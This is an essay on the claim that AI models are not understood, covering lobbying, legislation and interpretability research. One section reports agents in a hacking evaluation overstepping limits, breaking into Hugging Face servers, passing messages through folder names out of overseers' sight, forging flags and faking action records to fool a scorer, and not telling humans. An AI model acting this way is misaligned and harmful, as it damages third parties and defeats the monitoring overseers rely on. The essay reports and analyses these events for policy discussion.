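The usual reply is that not knowing can be reason enough for caution. Someone who can't identify a mushroom in the woods shouldn't eat it, even with no evidence that it is poisonous. But this is good advice only because some mushrooms are deadly and most people can easily get dinner elsewhere. A starving person might reasonably take the risk. The argument about AI likewise needs some evidence that models trained in this way do turn out to behave harmfully, and some reason to think that waiting would do less harm than it would prevent.

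Institutions already settle the second question in different ways. Amodei notes that lenders can't use a model for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain, so the burden there falls on whoever wants to use the model. For most other uses, a company can release a model unless somebody shows that it shouldn't.

Evidence on whether models turn out to behave harmfully was thin when Amodei wrote his essay. There is more of it now.

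### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to know how good the models were at hacking. There were 198 tasks that no model had solved, and some were impossible.

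Agents that were stuck discovered that they could leave each other messages by writing them as folder names in Artifactory, a system that supplied them with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

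On 10 July an agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three days, agents combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert led OpenAI to start investigating on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the intrusion the next day.

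The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to forge the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so most of those who attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, and Wijk and colleagues think the forged flags would have passed.

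The incident strongly supports the premise that the models are powerful enough to matter. It also shows another way the rule of three can fail, since the rule holds only if one failure doesn't make another more likely. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A developer who tested agents one at a time could get thousands of clean results and learn little about what they would do together. The damage came from a test of an unreleased model, so a company can't assume that testing a model is safe just because it hasn't been released.

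### Understanding or containment

Much of what went wrong had nothing to do with understanding a learned algorithm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble, and OpenAI's own documents give the details:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
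- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked Artifactory out of service. OpenAI repaired it and tightened security, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't realise that agents had been using it to communicate. Testing resumed on 7 July.

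OpenAI also had monitors that read what its models write while they reason, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff on duty on 27 June didn't. Still, OpenAI could have turned on the monitors, cut the agents off from Artifactory or stopped the run without being able to explain the model's parameters.

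The agents' reasoning was also visible. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included it, and found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical. They rarely stopped. A few refused, and none told a human. An AI system sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. The investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully. If an agent's stated reasons count as an explanation, the investigators have a better one for this attack than detectives get from many human suspects.

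Stated reasons leave some important questions open, though. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the incident to illustrate the difference between describing what an AI does and understanding it. In the transcripts, one agent suggested to the others that it send a polite email asking the owner of a private dataset for access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The agents respected this ethical limit in the middle of a hacking campaign that broke one most people would consider far more important. The reasoning shows that this happened, but nobody has explained why training produced a model that would hack systems but reject a polite email.

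Reading the reasoning was also difficult. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The copies made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, because agents had been practising how to deceive the scorer. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find.

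OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company still treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also think that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

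This break-in is better described as a containment failure. OpenAI had several chances to prevent it with methods it already had. This weakens the premise that a company can't guard against harm without explaining the algorithm, at least while models write down what they are doing. Newer models do this less reliably. But whether something similar will happen again depends on why the model behaved as it did, and the lack of understanding matters more for that question.

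OpenAI has a partial answer. It reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that training had rewarded some of this. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI believes these began because it trains models to work in teams, and the models carried the habit over to tasks they should have done alone. This explanation is plausible, and the company is changing its training accordingly. If it is wrong or incomplete, the changes may only teach models to avoid the particular behaviour OpenAI now looks for.

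METR wants independent researchers to check such explanations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. The investigation in July and August didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators couldn't question the research model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either, because it had shut the model down and encrypted it as a precaution.

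## How lawmakers and lobbyists have used the claim and its denial

In late 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said in a letter to President Biden and in written evidence to a House of Lords committee that AI models were no longer black boxes. Martin Casado, one of its partners, repeated this to a US Senate forum. The statement was false, as Casado and one of the letter's signatories later conceded. The firm was campaigning against limits on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the claim that nobody understands how AI models work weakened its case.

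### One sentence in three documents

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the letter followed within days. McNamara (2023), one of the signatories, complained in *Open Source AI* that the order's definitions were broad enough to stifle innovation. Other signatories included Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. LeCun had argued in 2017 that engineers usually build a technology before anyone can explain it, so he in particular did not need to claim that the problem had been solved.

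The letter and the Lords evidence contain an identical sentence about black boxes. Casado (2023) gave the Senate a slightly different version on 6 December, in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*.

| | Letter to Biden and Lords evidence | Casado's Senate statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem | "the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent" | "the reasoning behind their conclusions are not 'explainable'" |
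| What happened to it | "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" | "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" |
| The result | "thereby ensuring the integrity of open-source code models" | "ensuring the integrity of open source code models" |

The documents overlap elsewhere too. Casado told the senators that America's place as a "technological beacon" was a matter of national security as well as startups, and Andreessen Horowitz's *Written evidence on Large Language Models* has the same passage with the United Kingdom in place of America. The statements in the official records are therefore versions of one text, adapted for different audiences. Neither version of the statement names a paper, a method or a date that a reader could check.

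### Why the firm needed the denial

Casado based his safety argument for open models on ordinary software. When a developer publishes a program's code, he wrote, thousands of people "pore over each line" and find the flaws. This works fairly well for software because programmers can read the lines other programmers wrote, but volunteers won't find a flaw in a model by reading through the billions of numbers that make up its parameters.

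The black box problem is therefore the obvious objection to his argument. Casado raised it in the same paragraph and said that the industry had solved it. Publishing a model solves the problem when a company has denied access to it, but not when nobody can make sense of the model's numbers.

A better argument for open models would have been that outsiders can record and change their activations, which they can't do with a model they reach only through a company's website. Transluce could find out why Llama ranked 9.11 above 9.9 because Meta had published Llama's parameters. But anyone making this argument would have to admit that people don't understand the models yet, because the reason for openness is to let more people work on understanding them.

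A complete explanation of how the models work would have addressed only part of the government's concern. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in D.C* (2024) reported that officials worried about open models for national security reasons. One such worry is that someone will download a model, remove its safeguards and use it for an attack. Understanding the model perfectly might make the safeguards easier to remove.

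Casado put these arguments under the heading "Prohibition of Open Source AI", but Biden's order didn't prohibit any open model. It required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government, and it asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing parameters. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a stricter rule, under which companies would need a licence to develop the most advanced models. Casado warned that large companies would use licensing to shut out startups. Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, told Axios that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, is a reasonable concern whether or not anyone understands the models.

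### What researchers had found by then

The most likely candidate for the "recent advances" is a paper that Anthropic published in October 2023, a month before the letter. Anthropic's researchers had separated a language model's activations into features that people could recognise. This was real progress, but the model had a single layer with 512 neurons and was far too weak to hold a conversation. Anthropic didn't publish a similar result for a commercial model until May 2024.

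The way Anthropic presented its work may be partly to blame for the policy memo's statement that interpretability was solved. In 2023 Anthropic announced that the main remaining obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science, and an investor reading quickly could take that to mean the hard part was over. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, argued that Anthropic's publicity oversold its results and seemed to have led to the memo's statement. Commenters replied that Anthropic had never called the problem solved and that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's. Casper called their points "basically fair" but still thought that such publicity contributed to the misconception.

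The commenters had the stronger argument. A reader could overestimate the October paper, but it studied a one-layer model, and nobody could conclude from it that the issue was "resolved" without ignoring what the paper was about. Bowman had also written the opposite that April. More than a year after the letter, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions published a long survey of what the field still couldn't do (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

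Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team and co-wrote that survey, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* as saying that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article about the firm's campaign against a Californian AI safety bill, reports that he also called it "massively against the scientific consensus".

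### The concessions

Carmack conceded that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue", and said he hadn't proofread the letter. Casado acknowledged under pressure that it wasn't true. *Lies and deception* reports that Casado still had the letter pinned to the top of his Twitter page several months later. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any of the signatories has contacted either government to correct the record. They and the article's author oppose the firm on regulation, but anyone can check part of their account, because Senator Chuck Schumer's website still carries Casado's statement without a correction.

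Carmack's excuse is believable. People usually sign an open letter because they agree with what it asks for, and he wanted to protect open source software. The same must be true of many who signed the 2023 letter that included the claim and called for a pause. A long list of signatures shows support for a policy but is poor evidence for any one sentence in the letter.

The denial doesn't seem to have persuaded the Lords committee. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), which introduces the committee's report, still mentions the worry that people are building machines that "will exceed our understanding and control". But the committee shared the firm's concern about regulatory capture and wanted the government to protect competition. In the same month, Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024* (2024) shared the firm's evidence with a wide readership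 as a curiosity.

Andreessen Horowitz got much of what it wanted on open models anyway. In July 2024 the Biden administration concluded that there was no need to restrict them for the time being (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*). The Commerce Department's reason was that it lacked enough evidence to justify restrictions, not that anyone had solved the black box problem. A year later the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that put open source at the centre of American policy, as Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed in *The State of American AI Policy*. The plan also says that the workings of the most advanced models are poorly understood, and its drafters evidently saw no conflict between the two positions.

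By July 2026 the firm had signed another open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, alongside Arcee AI and many other companies. The signatories argue that open models can expand opportunity, strengthen competition and help reduce risk. Someone could have made the same arguments in 2023 without saying anything false about interpretability.

### From a top priority to a reminder

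Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had treated the claim as a problem for Congress. "Explain" was one of the five parts of his June 2023 AI framework. In the speech introducing the framework, he called AI a black box whose answers even experts can't always account for. He wanted users to be able to find out why a system gave one answer rather than another, and he asked companies to take the lead in making this possible.

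He then held a series of private forums with outside experts. OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* comes from the seventh, which covered transparency, explainability and copyright. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for inspecting private data and models, stressed that outside parties need to verify the safety of AI systems. A law can require a company to give outside inspectors the access they need first, but it can't require an explanation that doesn't exist.

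Casado gave his statement to the eighth forum. If the senators had believed him, they could have struck "Explain" off the list, or at least made it a legal requirement at once. Oddly, the denial supports the second option, because regulators could reasonably require companies to explain their models if the companies were able to.

In May 2024, Schumer's group published its conclusions. It noted that some existing laws require a clear understanding of how an automated system works, and that opaque systems might be unacceptable where those laws apply. It did not propose a general duty to explain what AI systems do. This was a modest result on an issue Schumer had presented as perhaps the most important of all, but it was realistic, because researchers didn't know how to produce the explanations Congress would have been demanding.

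### Sunak's reason for waiting

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, used the claim in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. He said that only the companies were testing the safety of their models, and that even they don't always fully understand what the models could become capable of. He concluded that governments shouldn't let companies mark their own homework, and he announced an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

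But Sunak also gave the lack of understanding as a reason not to regulate yet, the reverse of the usual argument. He asked how governments could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". People who think ignorance calls for caution have to say whether they mean caution in building AI or in passing laws about it, and Sunak chose caution in passing laws. His position makes sense if a country can learn about the technology faster than the technology becomes dangerous, but if the danger grows faster, even well-informed laws will come too late.

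At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which attributes part of the risk to capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The United States and China both signed, which was easy because the declaration doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule. It is also more about what models can do, which people can test, than how they do it.

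In June 2025, VandeHei and Allen took the opposite view from Sunak in their column about how little anyone knows. They discussed a budget bill, just passed by the House of Representatives, that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. Neither the companies nor Congress, they wrote, understands how powerful AI will be in a year, let alone in ten. That is a good argument against blocking state regulation for a decade, but it doesn't depend on the claim that nobody understands how the models work. Engineers understood every part of the first telephones and still couldn't have predicted what telephones would be like ten years later. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, though many senators had other reasons, such as protecting their states' powers.

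The International AI Safety Report 2026 comes closest to an official scientific position. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and about 30 governments supported it. The report says that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. It lists this as one of several technical reasons that AI risks are hard to manage, along with the unpredictable arrival of new abilities and the gap between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. It doesn't recommend specific policies.

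### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's July 2025 plan, which mainly aims to speed up AI, uses nearly the same words: "The inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." It qualifies this more carefully than most newspapers have, adding that technologists know at a high level how large language models work but often can't explain why a model produced a specific output.

The drafters reason that if people can't explain a model's outputs, they have trouble predicting its behaviour, and so can't easily use it in defence, national security or other work where lives depend on it. Research breakthroughs would therefore let the United States use AI more fully in those areas. The government treats the lack of understanding as an obstacle it wants to remove so that it can deploy AI in weapons and intelligence work. Sanders would later use the same claim to argue for stopping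 AI development.

The plan recommends that DARPA, the US defence research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control (keeping a system from doing harm even if it tries to) and robustness (resistance to attacks such as jailbreaks). The Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Science Foundation would take part. The plan also recommends that the government's next research strategy prioritise these subjects, and that agencies organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses.

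These recommendations have no budget or deadline. An agency can start a programme with money it already has, but only Congress can give it more. DARPA had already run a similar programme, Explainable AI, which Knight described in his 2017 article. It began that year and ended in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It produced ways of showing, for example, which part of a photograph had led a network to its answer, but no way to read the algorithm of a large language model. A new programme would therefore have to do more than repeat it.

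Companies have meanwhile pursued their own research. In a September 2026 account of the field, VandeHei and Allen quoted Google DeepMind, which calls its free tools for looking inside models "a microscope". If companies are already building such tools, a government programme is most useful for research that companies have little reason to pay for, such as independent checks of their explanations.

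### Two bills from Bernie Sanders

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of large AI data centres. The claim would have fit naturally in the findings section, which gives the sponsor's reasons for the bill, but the findings instead contain two lists of prominent people. The first, with ten names, is mostly about lost jobs and the power of the AI industry, and the second is about calls to regulate, slow or pause AI. Amodei is on both lists, but neither includes his statement that developers don't understand their own creations.

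The bill's findings also quote the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. The quotation starts partway through the sentence after the letter's version of the claim, with the questions about propaganda, jobs and loss of control. Whoever drafted the findings must have seen the claim and left it out.

They had little need for the claim. Under the bill, construction could resume only after Congress passed laws covering, among other things, workers' share of the economic gains, electricity prices, the environment and union jobs. None of these depends on understanding a neural network. One other condition is related to the claim, though. The government would have to review AI products before release to make sure they are "safe and effective", as it does with drugs. Reviewers would then have to decide, as developers already do, how much they can conclude when a product passes its tests.

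Six months later, Sanders put the claim near the centre of his case. On 3 September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders said the heads of the biggest AI companies openly admit that they "do not fully understand the technology" and are losing control of it. The announcement came after the Hugging Face break-in, which it describes at length.

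The first half of Sanders' statement is accurate, and he kept the word "fully". The second half goes further than the companies have. The announcement itself says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each acknowledged particular cases in which their agents broke into other companies' systems, which is not the same as accepting that the technology as a whole is slipping out of their control.

Sanders and Casar also accuse the companies of breaking their word. All three had said that they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and Sanders and Casar say in their announcement that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. That is too strong in OpenAI's case, since VandeHei and Allen report that the company slowed its most advanced training after the break-in to put stronger security in place. The slowdown may not have been enough, but it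 was a meaningful step.

The claim is again absent from the details of the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it would ban by what they can do. A system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or if somebody could easily modify it to reach human-level performance. A developer who understood every parameter of such a system would still be breaking the law and could go to prison for up to 20 years.

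The pause doesn't depend on understanding either. It would end once a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported a ban with conditions closer to Sanders' own argument. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Sanders had quoted this in his March bill. Progress in interpretability could help to end that ban, but not the pause in the September bill.

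### The case against the ban

Most of the arguments Casado made in 2023 against licensing apply more strongly to a ban. He warned that if American development slowed, China would catch up in cybersecurity, intelligence and warfare, and that the technology would then spread on China's terms. A pause in one country is a serious risk if a rival keeps developing the technology. Sanders and Casar seem to accept this, since their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent other countries from building superintelligence. But the pause would begin before any agreement existed, and they don't say what would happen if nobody else signed.

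Supporters can reply that winning a race to build a machine nobody can control is not a victory. This is right if the machine is likely to be uncontrollable, but the claim can't establish that. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence for that worry, but it also supports the other side, because OpenAI could have prevented it with monitors it already had. A critic of the bill could argue that Congress should try requiring companies to use their monitors before it bans the technology.

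The definition is another weak point. "Match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks" could cover models already on sale, depending on which humans, which tasks and how broad a range. In the announcement, the same ban covers systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher threshold. A company needs to know which threshold applies before it starts training, especially when the penalties include what Sanders and Casar call the corporate death penalty.

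The clause about easy modification would also be hard on open models, because a company that publishes its parameters, unlike one that keeps them private, can't decide who modifies the model. It would have to foresee what anyone might do with it. Casado complained in 2023 about a prohibition of open source AI that didn't exist, but this bill might amount to one for the most capable models.

A ban would also deprive people of any benefits of the forbidden systems, such as new treatments for diseases. Nobody can measure those benefits or the danger in advance. Sanders treats the uncertainty about danger as a reason to stop, while Casado treats the uncertainty about benefits as a reason to continue. Both need an argument about how large the danger and benefits are, which they can't infer from ignorance of how models work.

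Yudkowsky and Soares do connect the claim to a pause. They write that each new generation of models is usually much more complex than the last, so interpretability is unlikely to catch up at its current pace. If developers stopped, researchers could keep studying the models that already exist. This argument assumes that researchers would use the time well and that old models are similar enough to new ones for the results to apply. It is still a better reason for a pause than the admissions alone, but it is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, which would remain in force after researchers had caught up.

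### When the law depends on it

A senator can mention the claim in a speech without affecting what companies must do. One way to tell whether a legal duty depends on the claim is to ask what the duty would require if researchers published a complete explanation of every AI model.

A complete explanation of how language models work would hardly change American lending law, but it would remove an obstacle to using them in lending. Since the 1970s, lenders that turn someone down have had to give the specific main reasons, such as too much debt for the applicant's income. A language model that decides on applications will readily give a reason if asked, but that reason may have little to do with how it decided. Claude, for example, said it had carried the 1 in an addition it had done another way. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders that failing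 to understand their own methods was no defence for not giving reasons. Amodei calls requirements to explain decisions a "legal blocker" to using AI.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and postponed it the following year. As passed, it would have required companies to tell people the principal reasons when an AI system contributed to a decision against them on matters such as jobs, housing or health care. To support this, legislators again needed only to believe that people have a right to reasons, not that nobody understands AI.

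The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about opacity. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets public benefits, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The preamble gives the opacity and complexity of certain AI systems as the reason for this requirement. Providers must supply instructions, known limitations, accuracy figures and similar information, but not a full account of the learned algorithm, which nobody could give for a large language model. Another article entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. An employer could satisfy this by explaining that the system ranked the applicants and a manager interviewed the top ten, even if nobody could say why the system ranked one applicant eleventh.

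Europe's new product liability rules depend on opacity more directly. Suppose an AI system that controls a boiler overheats it and starts a fire. The owner would normally have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the fire. Under the new directive, if technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove and the owner can show that it is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise. EU countries must apply this to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If experts could read a model's algorithm, they could testify about what went wrong, and owners would seldom need the presumption.

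California's law on frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, would be the same whether or not companies understood their models. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Legislators can justify these rules equally well by pointing out that companies don't understand their models or that companies know many things about them and don't always share what they know.

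### One premise, several policies

People have therefore used the same claim to argue for banning AI systems, studying them, selling them to the army and leaving them alone for now. Each position depends on at least one further premise, and the main disagreement is usually about that premise.

| Policy | Example | What it needs besides the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A permanent ban | Sanders and Casar | The systems could do harm that nobody can undo, and no milder rule would prevent it |
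| A temporary pause | Sanders and Casar | Waiting would prevent more harm than it causes, even if other countries don't wait |
| Government research | AI Action Plan | Research can produce useful explanations, and companies won't do enough of it themselves |
| A duty to give reasons | US lending law | People have a right to know why somebody decided against them |
| A lighter burden of proof | EU product liability | The company should bear the cost when nobody can find out what went wrong |
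| Disclosure | California | Companies know things about their models that outsiders could act on |
| Waiting to legislate | Sunak | Governments will learn enough before anything very bad happens |

A government could pay for research, require disclosure and make companies liable for damage at the same time, and Amodei argues for both research and disclosure from the same premise. But the ban conflicts with Sunak's delay, and someone who believes only that nobody understands the models has no basis for choosing between them.

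The premise behind this research may be wrong. If Gyges is right that some advanced systems will have no explanation shorter than the system itself, every project in a DARPA programme could succeed and a general could still not know when to trust a model. The government would then have to rely on something else, such as restricting what the model is allowed to do. The Action Plan recommends that the programme also cover control and robustness, which is a sensible hedge.

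Disclosure rules depend least on the claim and would be useful whether or not it is true. OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. They didn't need to understand the agents' parameters to record this and report it to a regulator.

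## The claim as a case for interpretability research

If nobody understands how AI models work, one obvious response is to fund research to find out. Amodei argues for this in his April 2025 essay. He thinks nobody can stop the technology's progress, but people can influence the order in which things happen, and he wants interpretability to succeed before models reach "an overwhelming level of power".

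### "Essentially unprecedented"

Amodei's statement that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented" is hard to reconcile with one of his own footnotes, which lists systems that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail: economies, snowflakes, cellular automata, human evolution and brain development. Snowflakes and evolution aren't technology, so they don't contradict him. Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that a computer updates by a simple rule, come closer to contradicting him because the patterns they produce often surprise the people who wrote the rule.

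A better counterexample is growing plants, which Amodei uses as a comparison for training. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. By choosing which plants to keep, they turned a wild grass into maize, which is surely a technology, without knowing what had changed inside the plant.

Amodei could more easily defend the narrower claim that nobody had previously made a machine that could write software and discuss philosophy without knowing the procedure the machine used. That is enough for his argument, and the precedents support it. Plant breeders became much better at their work once biologists had explained heredity, and he hopes for something similar in AI.

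### The risks he blames on opacity

Amodei writes that many of the risks of generative AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity". The main one is harmful behaviour that no developer intended, but he has others in mind:

- Developers can't find every jailbreak in advance, or tell what dangerous knowledge a model has.
- Companies avoid using models where a few mistakes could be very costly.
- A model can predict DNA and protein data well without teaching biologists anything.
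- Nobody can judge whether a model is sentient, and its own reports are little help because training might have taught it to pretend to be okay.

The word "consequences" fits some of these problems better than others. The biologists' problem is plainly a consequence of opacity. Misuse isn't, because some people will want help with a weapon however well the developer understands the model, though interpretability might help the developer refuse them. Amodei says only that understanding a model's workings would help settle whether it is sentient. Even a complete account might not be enough, because philosophers disagree about which computations, if any, are conscious.

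### An MRI for AI

Amodei wants a "brain scan" for models, a checkup with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other problems. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, scanning the model, retraining it to fix any problems they found, and scanning it again.

In another footnote, he compares the scan to a hidden exam. Training can reward a model for merely appearing to behave well, so developers need a check that training hasn't influenced. He therefore advises them to be very hesitant to train a model on the scan's results, and not to consult the scan too often while still changing the model.

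Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of scans matters. Suppose a model has a hidden fault, and the scan misses such faults one time in ten. The developer retrains the model up to 20 times. None of these attempts removes the fault, but each changes the model enough to give the scan a fresh chance of missing it. The probability that at least one of the 20 versions passes is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

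A developer who scans once and gives up if the model fails has a 10% chance of releasing a faulty model, compared with 88% for one who keeps retraining until a version passes.

The medical comparison also leaves out that doctors learned to read scans by checking them against what surgeons later found in the same patients. Interpretability researchers have no such record of which commercial models are deceptive. They can instead plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what the fault is to find it.

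### The race and the three requests

Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, such AI could arrive three to nine years before reliable interpretability. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, though he added that partial progress would help too.

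He first asks for more interpretability research and encourages Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. Anthropic, he writes, will try to use interpretability to win customers in industries that value explanations, so competitors who don't want this to happen should invest in it too. He also invites neuroscientists to switch fields, since it is much easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains.

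Second, he asks for light disclosure rules. Companies would have to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He doesn't want a law that requires the scans themselves, because it isn't clear what exactly it should require companies to do.

The third proposal is for export controls on chips, to keep China behind. He argues that if democratic countries had a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems. But by his own dates, the smallest gap between the arrival of those systems and interpretability being ready is more than two years, so the plan works only if the research goes faster than he was willing to bet.

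A further difficulty, which he partly acknowledges in a footnote, is that a country can use its lead to give this research more time only if its companies slow down. He is "quite skeptical" that they would, given how much money AI is worth. He thinks it would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. So the research needs extra time that companies would probably allow only if the research had already succeeded.

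Events have turned out better for Amodei than this suggests. In 2025 he compared slowing the market down to stopping a freight train with his toe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 then provided strong evidence of danger without any help from interpretability, since investigators could read what the agents had written. OpenAI then slowed its most advanced training. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises that by 15 January 2027 it will either publish options for governments that want to target the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

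Amodei presents all three requests as good ideas anyway, with few meaningful downsides. This is fair for the research and mostly fair for disclosure. Export controls are more controversial, because they cost American chipmakers sales and give China a reason to develop its own chips. He had long supported them for other reasons, and someone who rejects those reasons is unlikely to change their mind for the sake of interpretability.

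### Who else is asking

A month before the essay appeared, researchers from Northeastern University, Goodfire, Transluce and MIT sent the White House a similar argument, though they said little about catastrophe. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue that the country that learns to interpret AI will dominate it, as drug companies that understand biochemistry dominate medicine. They compare today's AI companies to AOL, which sold internet access to millions of Americans in the 1990s and then lost out to companies such as Google that made the web easier to use.

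The comparison with AOL is weak. Google won by helping people find web pages, which has little to do with explaining a learned algorithm. The complaint about access is much stronger. Researchers who wanted to look inside reasoning models mostly studied DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, because OpenAI gave them no way to examine its own.

Bau and colleagues propose to solve this with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets outside researchers run their code on the same secure system as a model, so they can examine its computations without being able to copy its parameters. They ask for steady funding for NDIF and similar projects, government computers for interpretability research, and a working group at NIST, the federal standards agency. These measures would help when a model is a black box because a company has denied access to it. Bau and colleagues are also sure that the other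 kind of black box can be understood, writing that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". Their best evidence is that researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. That is impressive, but those few concepts are only a small part of AlphaZero's algorithm.

A diagram in their submission shows Anthropic and OpenAI as companies whose closed models block innovation. Amodei's essay calls for many more academics to study AI models, but doesn't offer them access to Claude's internals.

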